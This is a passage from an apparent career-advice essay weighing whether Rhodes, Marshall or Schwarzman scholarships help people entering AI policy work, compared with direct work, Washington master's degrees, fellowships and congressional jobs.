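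The adviser also pointed out that PhD students do useful work, so a PhD is more like an entry-level research job than several more years of school. This argument is strong for a scholar who takes a research degree and studies, say, how governments could check that companies are following AI rules. It is weaker for a taught master's, where students spend most of their time on classes and assignments. But a doctorate takes longer, and a scholar who started one in 2028 would be unlikely to finish before 2031.

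These scholarships also differ from PhDs, which some careers require, so that skipping the degree means choosing a different career. No policy job requires a Rhodes, so a person who skips it can start the same career sooner.

One commenter thought the adviser had understated the case for urgency. The AI safety community was probably growing by more than 40% a year, and might still be growing by 10–20% when the danger arrived. The commenter therefore estimated that work to build the community was worth 10–20% more for each year sooner it was done, and that a year of work now could be worth 3 to 10 times as much as a year of work a decade later. Some work also has to be done in sequence, so 100 people can't do in one year what ten people can do in ten.

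Those multiples are for a ten-year delay, but a Rhodes takes two years. At 10–20% a year, work done two years earlier is worth 21–44% more. That much smaller effect would still cancel out the benefit of a scholarship that made someone 20% more effective. But the rates are guesses, and they describe community building, which may not be much like work in a Senate office.

The adviser replied that a PhD mostly replaces a person's least experienced years of work. Someone who starts later may also understand the technology better, and experienced people become more useful as a field fills with juniors who need direction. A two-year taught degree gives people much less experience to pass on. The adviser also noted that leaving a PhD is easier than getting into one later. This is even more true of the Rhodes, because winners can leave early but can't defer. But leaving early won't help much if a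 scholar decides to do so only once AGI has arrived.

### Encode, and career capital from direct work

Direct work can also build career capital faster than study. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Sneha Revanur, who in high school read a ProPublica investigation into biased software in the criminal justice system. Before Californians voted on Proposition 25, which would have let similar algorithms help decide who got bail, Revanur organised other students against it. After the measure failed, she turned the network into Encode, which 80,000 Hours calls the largest youth movement focused on AI risk policy.

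Encode later sponsored SB 53, a California law that requires more transparency from the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Revanur thus helped change the law and gained the kind of reputation and contacts that people hope to get from a scholarship. She started well before she could have applied for one. A student worried about AI arriving in 2027 could also start policy work before graduating.

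Revanur's success shows what is possible, but 80,000 Hours chose the example because it went well, just as scholarship programmes choose which graduates to feature. Plenty of student campaigns achieve little. Instead of founding an organisation, most people who turn down a scholarship will take a junior job or a fellowship, where they may learn a lot but have little say over what a law contains.

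## What a scholarship adds compared with other routes into AI policy

People who can win a Rhodes tend to do well whether or not they win it. They have excellent grades, strong references and leadership experience, which would also help them get a job in Congress. Some of scholars' later success therefore comes from who the selectors choose rather than from what the scholarship does for them, which researchers call a selection effect.

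Because of this effect, a list of famous alumni is little help in deciding whether to apply. Suppose 10% of Rhodes Scholars eventually reach senior government posts, and 8% of losing finalists do too. If the two groups were equally able to begin with, the scholarship raised scholars' chances by two percentage points, and 8% of them would have reached those posts without it.

### Attempts to measure the effect

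Nobody appears to have published a comparison of winners and losing finalists for any of the three scholarships. *Generating Leaders in an Age of Diversity*, by Boston College researcher Karen Arnold, reports a survey of 874 Americans who won the Rhodes between 1947 and 1992. Arnold planned to compare them with unsuccessful finalists, but Rhodes Trust officials in Britain declined to approve this. She instead used 148 members of Phi Beta Kappa, an honour society for top students, from the same colleges and years.

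A quarter of the Rhodes Scholars had reached the top level of Arnold's scale of public leadership, compared with none of the Phi Beta Kappa members. That level covers senior officials and federal judges, but also university presidents, celebrated authors and partners at large law firms. The gap could come entirely from selection, because colleges elect people to Phi Beta Kappa for their grades, without an interview, while Rhodes selectors look for future leaders.

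Even with the Trust's help, a small effect would be hard to detect. Ten years of American competitions produce 320 winners and about 2,060 losing finalists. With groups of that size, chance alone could easily produce a gap of two percentage points between them.

Scholars mostly think the award helped. In Arnold's survey, 93% said it had affected the course of their lives, and two-thirds said it had influenced their success. Many interviewees saw no direct professional benefit and instead valued the friendships and personal growth. But the scholarship's name did seem to help some people reach top graduate programmes, influential contacts and senior jobs more quickly, and this was more common among public servants, lawyers and executives than among scientists and academics. That is mildly encouraging for someone who wants to work in government.

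The network may be more useful under some administrations than others. Of the Rhodes Scholars Arnold's team surveyed in 2001–02, 62% were Democrats and 15% were Republicans. Younger classes may differ, but if the balance is similar, a scholar looking for a political appointment under a Republican president will have fewer alumni to ask for help.

Like the scholars' own accounts, the official evidence on the Marshall doesn't show how much winning adds to a career. According to the Marshall Aid Commemoration Commission's *Impact Report* (2021), 94% of alumni who answered a 2020 survey agreed that the scholarship's prestige had helped their careers, and 49% had held senior public, political or charitable positions. The report gives no figures for similar people who didn't win. It also says that 64% of alumni gained further qualifications after the Marshall. According to the UK government's *Response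 to the Independent Review of FCDO Funded Scholarship Schemes*, the review saw value in keeping all the scholarships funded by the British foreign ministry in their current form, but that finding doesn't measure what a winner gains.

### Evidence from other awards

The Commonwealth Scholarship Commission, which runs a separate British scheme for students from Commonwealth countries, surveys comparable people who didn't get an award. Harrison, Anwar and colleagues (2026), in *Skills, Networks, and Development Impact*, found that the scheme's alumni were more likely than this group to take on leadership roles, start projects and set up new organisations or departments. The link between winning an award and wider impact, such as on national policy, was fairly modest in the first few years.

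Nobody knows whether the effect of a scholarship grows later, because the Commonwealth Scholarship Commission has almost no long-term data on the people who missed out. In its *CSC Contribution Analysis Report* (2024), the comparison group falls from 919 people at the start to 147 after two years and 22 after four. The British Treasury rated the Commission's evidence at level 2 out of 5 in 2022, and acknowledged that level 3 would be hard to reach for any international scholarship. The results may also overstate what an American would gain from a Marshall. Many Commonwealth Scholars could not have done an equivalent degree without the award, whereas a Marshall winner could probably get a free place at Princeton.

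A study of American science fellowships comes much closer to the comparison Arnold wanted. The US National Science Foundation pays for three years of graduate study for its fellows, and gives honourable mentions recognition but no money. *Training across the academy* (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D’Agostino, 2021) followed 3,678 winners and honourable mentions from 1995 to 2005, matching them so that the two groups looked similar beforehand. Winning raised the chance of finishing a PhD by 2.5 percentage points and of going into an academic research post by 4.3 points, but had no statistically significant effect on getting a tenure-track job. Winners also published more and worked with more co-authors, though this effect was weaker among the most productive students.

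A Rhodes may help a career more than the science fellowship in the study did. The Rhodes is more famous, and the study's runners-up received honourable mentions, which carry some prestige themselves, so the study probably understates the value of a well-known name. Still, the winners and runners-up had fairly similar careers, even though the fellowship was worth well over $100,000.

### What elite colleges do for their students

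The evidence on undergraduate degrees is stronger. In *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2026) studied 12 "Ivy-Plus" colleges (the Ivy League, Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago). Attending one instead of the average flagship public university raised a student's chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by 50%, nearly doubled their chance of going to an elite graduate school, and almost tripled their chance of working at a prestigious firm.

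To separate these effects from selection, the economists compared the careers of waiting-list applicants who got in with the careers of those who didn't. Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2023) explain in an earlier version of *Diversifying Society’s Leaders?* that a college may take one of these applicants over another because its orchestra needs a particular instrument. If the admitted applicants were better, other Ivy-Plus colleges would have been more likely to admit them too. Those colleges were not, so admission from the waiting list seems to be close to luck.

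Chetty and colleagues compared students who were admitted to the same set of colleges but chose different ones. Those who chose an Ivy-Plus college were significantly more likely to reach the top 1% of earners, although the effect on average earnings was very small. An earlier study by the economists Stacy Dale and Alan Krueger made the same comparison and also found that going to a more selective college made little difference to average earnings, but it did not examine the chance of reaching the top 1%.

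If a scholarship works the same way, it may do little for the typical winner but improve the odds of getting one of a few very senior posts. That could matter a lot in AI governance, where a small number of officials make important decisions.

A scholarship probably has a smaller effect, though. Half of all Rhodes Scholars come from Ivy-Plus colleges, so those scholars already have a famous university on their CV and many well-connected friends. Chetty and colleagues found that admission helps most when a student's fallback is weak, and someone who could win a Rhodes usually has very good alternatives. The study also measured success by earnings, graduate school and prestigious employers, but not by whether people went on to write AI policy.

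A scholarship probably helps students from less famous colleges more, but it may not close the whole gap between them and students from more famous ones. In Arnold's survey, Rhodes Scholars who had been undergraduates at Harvard, Yale or Princeton were more likely than other Rhodes Scholars to become public leaders.

### Two careers in AI policy

Jeffrey Ding went to Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar from the University of Iowa and became one of the best-known American experts on Chinese AI. 80,000 Hours describes Ding's career without mentioning the scholarship. In its account, Ding saw that many people were interested in AI in China but few knew much about it, and so began translating Chinese-language articles for a newsletter, which grew to 17,000 subscribers. Ding is now an assistant professor of political science and has testified to the US Senate.

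Anyone who read Chinese well could have started that newsletter without going to Oxford, but Ding started it while studying there, when the city had one of the few research groups on AI governance. The scholarship may have given him time and colleagues, while the newsletter gave him his reputation. We can't tell from one career how much each contributed, but his shows that a scholar can do valuable direct work before finishing a degree.

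Tarun Chhabra, a Marshall Scholar, took a more traditional path: he worked at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy, in 2016–17 and returned in 2021 as senior director for technology and national security. The Marshall Aid Commemoration Commission lists four other alumni who worked for the Council in 2021, including Kurt Campbell, who coordinated policy on the Indo-Pacific. That is a lot for a scholarship that had chosen a little over 2,000 people since 1953. But Chhabra also had a Harvard law degree and had worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and either could have led to the White House without the Marshall.

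Senior posts like these also tend to come decades after the scholarship. William Burns won a Marshall in 1978 and became deputy secretary of state in 2011. Lisa Cook won one in 1986 and joined the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, more than 20 years later. People with short AI timelines can't count on having that long.

These people, like the graduates whom scholarship programmes choose to feature, are well known because their careers went well. Alumni reports don't include finalists who didn't win a scholarship but still went on to work in the White House.

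### Degrees and jobs in Washington

For Americans who want to work on federal policy, 80,000 Hours recommends a policy master's in Washington and does not generally recommend programmes abroad, which counts against all three scholarships. Georgetown is 80,000 Hours' top suggestion for many readers. An estimated 80% or more of its security studies students work or intern during the degree, often full-time. Most teachers at Washington's policy schools teach part-time and also have policy jobs. Georgetown students can also get research jobs at CSET, which works on AI. A student who does so graduates with a master's and up to two years of policy experience, whereas a Rhodes Scholar may graduate with only the degree.

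80,000 Hours adds that four of the five most common universities among White House staff in 2011 were in Washington, as were four of the top five among congressional staff with graduate degrees in 2019. Like lists of famous scholars, these figures don't show how much attending helped, because Washington schools are large and attract people who already want policy jobs.

A policy fellowship gets people into government faster than a scholarship does. 80,000 Hours considers fellowships among the best ways into policy work, since they combine first-hand experience with pay, training, mentors and contacts. Many require an advanced degree, but recent graduates can apply for the Horizon Fellowship, which places people in Washington to work on emerging technology, and for TechCongress's Congressional Innovation Fellowship. For a college senior, either is a more direct alternative to a Rhodes than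 a master's.

People who would rather do research can apply to be research scholars at GovAI, a British organisation that studies AI governance. The post lasts about a year and pays a salary. It is probably a better test than a taught master's of whether someone is good at AI policy research, because the whole job is publishing such research.

Working for a legislator requires no graduate degree. A common path is to start in the office of a member who is active on AI and later move to a committee, where staff write more of the bills. The main drawback is that these jobs are nearly always partisan, while a scholarship doesn't tie its winner to a party. Someone who works for a legislator from one party will find it hard to get a political appointment from a president of the other. State legislatures are another option. They move faster than Congress and their jobs are less competitive, although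 a federal law could override what they pass.

People can also get into the White House very young without a scholarship. 80,000 Hours describes Elena, a student on a technical degree who spent a summer in Washington, sleeping on a friend's couch and having coffee with everyone she could meet in policy. One of those meetings led to an internship in the executive branch, and at 21 she was working on pandemic prevention at the White House. 80,000 Hours calls the case extreme, but a summer in Washington takes much less time than two years at Oxford.

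| Route | Time | Money | Most useful contacts | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodes or Marshall | Usually 2 years | Fees and stipend | Scholars in many fields, senior alumni | About 3–4% of endorsed candidates |
| Schwarzman | 1 year | Fees and stipend | Chinese and international classmates | About 3% of applicants |
| Washington master's with a job | Usually 2 years, partly working | Fees, offset by pay and aid | Officials, policy staff, classmates in policy jobs | Often 15–50% at top schools |
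| Horizon Fellowship | Fixed term | Paid | Host office, other fellows | Recent graduates may apply |
| GovAI research scholar | About 1 year | Paid | AI governance researchers | Ability to do research |
| Congressional staff | Open-ended | Paid, but often modestly | Members, staff, lobbyists | No graduate degree needed, but partisan |

Someone could also combine these routes, for example by working for a senator for a year, taking a Schwarzman scholarship and then applying for a fellowship. But each step takes time, and a person who already has a good policy job gains less from a scholarship's prestige.

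### The end of the Presidential Management Fellows programme

A graduate degree no longer offers a way into the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which for decades recruited people with advanced degrees into federal jobs and prepared them for leadership. President Trump ordered its termination in February 2025. 80,000 Hours had cited the programme as an example of the prestigious opportunities that a good master's could lead to.

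The closure makes any master's degree a little less valuable to people who want to join the civil service. It may hurt Washington schools more in one respect, because they supplied a disproportionate share of the fellows, but their students can still get to know an agency by working there during the degree. A Rhodes Scholar who returns from Oxford without government experience has lost a structured route into government and has fewer alternatives.

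### People who are not American, or want to work outside the US

A foreign Rhodes Scholar who wants to work on US policy has a harder time, because most federal jobs require citizenship. Some congressional jobs are open to green card holders, and many think tanks hire foreigners, but an Oxford degree doesn't give a graduate the right to work in the US. 80,000 Hours explains that international graduates of American master's programs can usually work there for a year after finishing, or three years if the degree counts as science or technology. Some policy degrees qualify for the three years, including Georgetown's Master of Public Policy.

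The Rhodes makes much more sense for someone who wants to work on AI policy in Britain. Oxford is about an hour from London by train, so students can meet officials and researchers during term, much as Georgetown students do in Washington. Britain also has specialist employers, such as GovAI and the government's AI Security Institute. The advice about Washington schools applies only to careers in US policy, so someone from India or Kenya who plans to go home may also benefit from the Rhodes, though that depends partly on how much employers there value an Oxford degree.

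An American who takes a Marshall to prepare for work on British or transatlantic policy is in a similar position. Being away from Washington is less of a disadvantage if the job is in London, although some British security posts are closed to foreigners.

### Ties to China and security clearances

A year at Tsinghua can help someone work on China but make it harder to do that work inside the US government. Many jobs in intelligence, defence and national security require a security clearance, which can take many months. The standard questionnaire asks about recent foreign travel and close or continuing contact with foreign nationals. Investigators then consider whether those ties could expose the person to pressure from another government.

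Studying in China does not automatically disqualify anyone, but investigators are likely to ask about the very contacts that make the Schwarzman attractive, such as professors who advise the Chinese government and classmates who may join it. A student who stays in close touch with them may face a longer investigation than one who makes few friends. Agencies don't publish refusal rates for people who have studied in China, so nobody outside government can say how large the risk is. Students at Oxford also make foreign friends and travel, but these ties are usually much easier to explain because Britain is a close ally.

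Employers who don't require a clearance may also have doubts about a Schwarzman Scholar's year in China. Suspicion of China is common in both parties, and a congressional office hiring someone to work on chip exports might prefer a candidate who hasn't studied there. A think tank that studies Chinese AI might see the year as an advantage.

Someone who wants to know China well and keep a base in Washington could instead take Johns Hopkins's joint degree with Tsinghua. It also requires living in China, which raises some of the same security clearance problems, but it offers classmates and teachers who know the federal government. Those most worried about clearance could study Chinese in the United States and analyse published Chinese documents, which is close to what Ding did in his newsletter.
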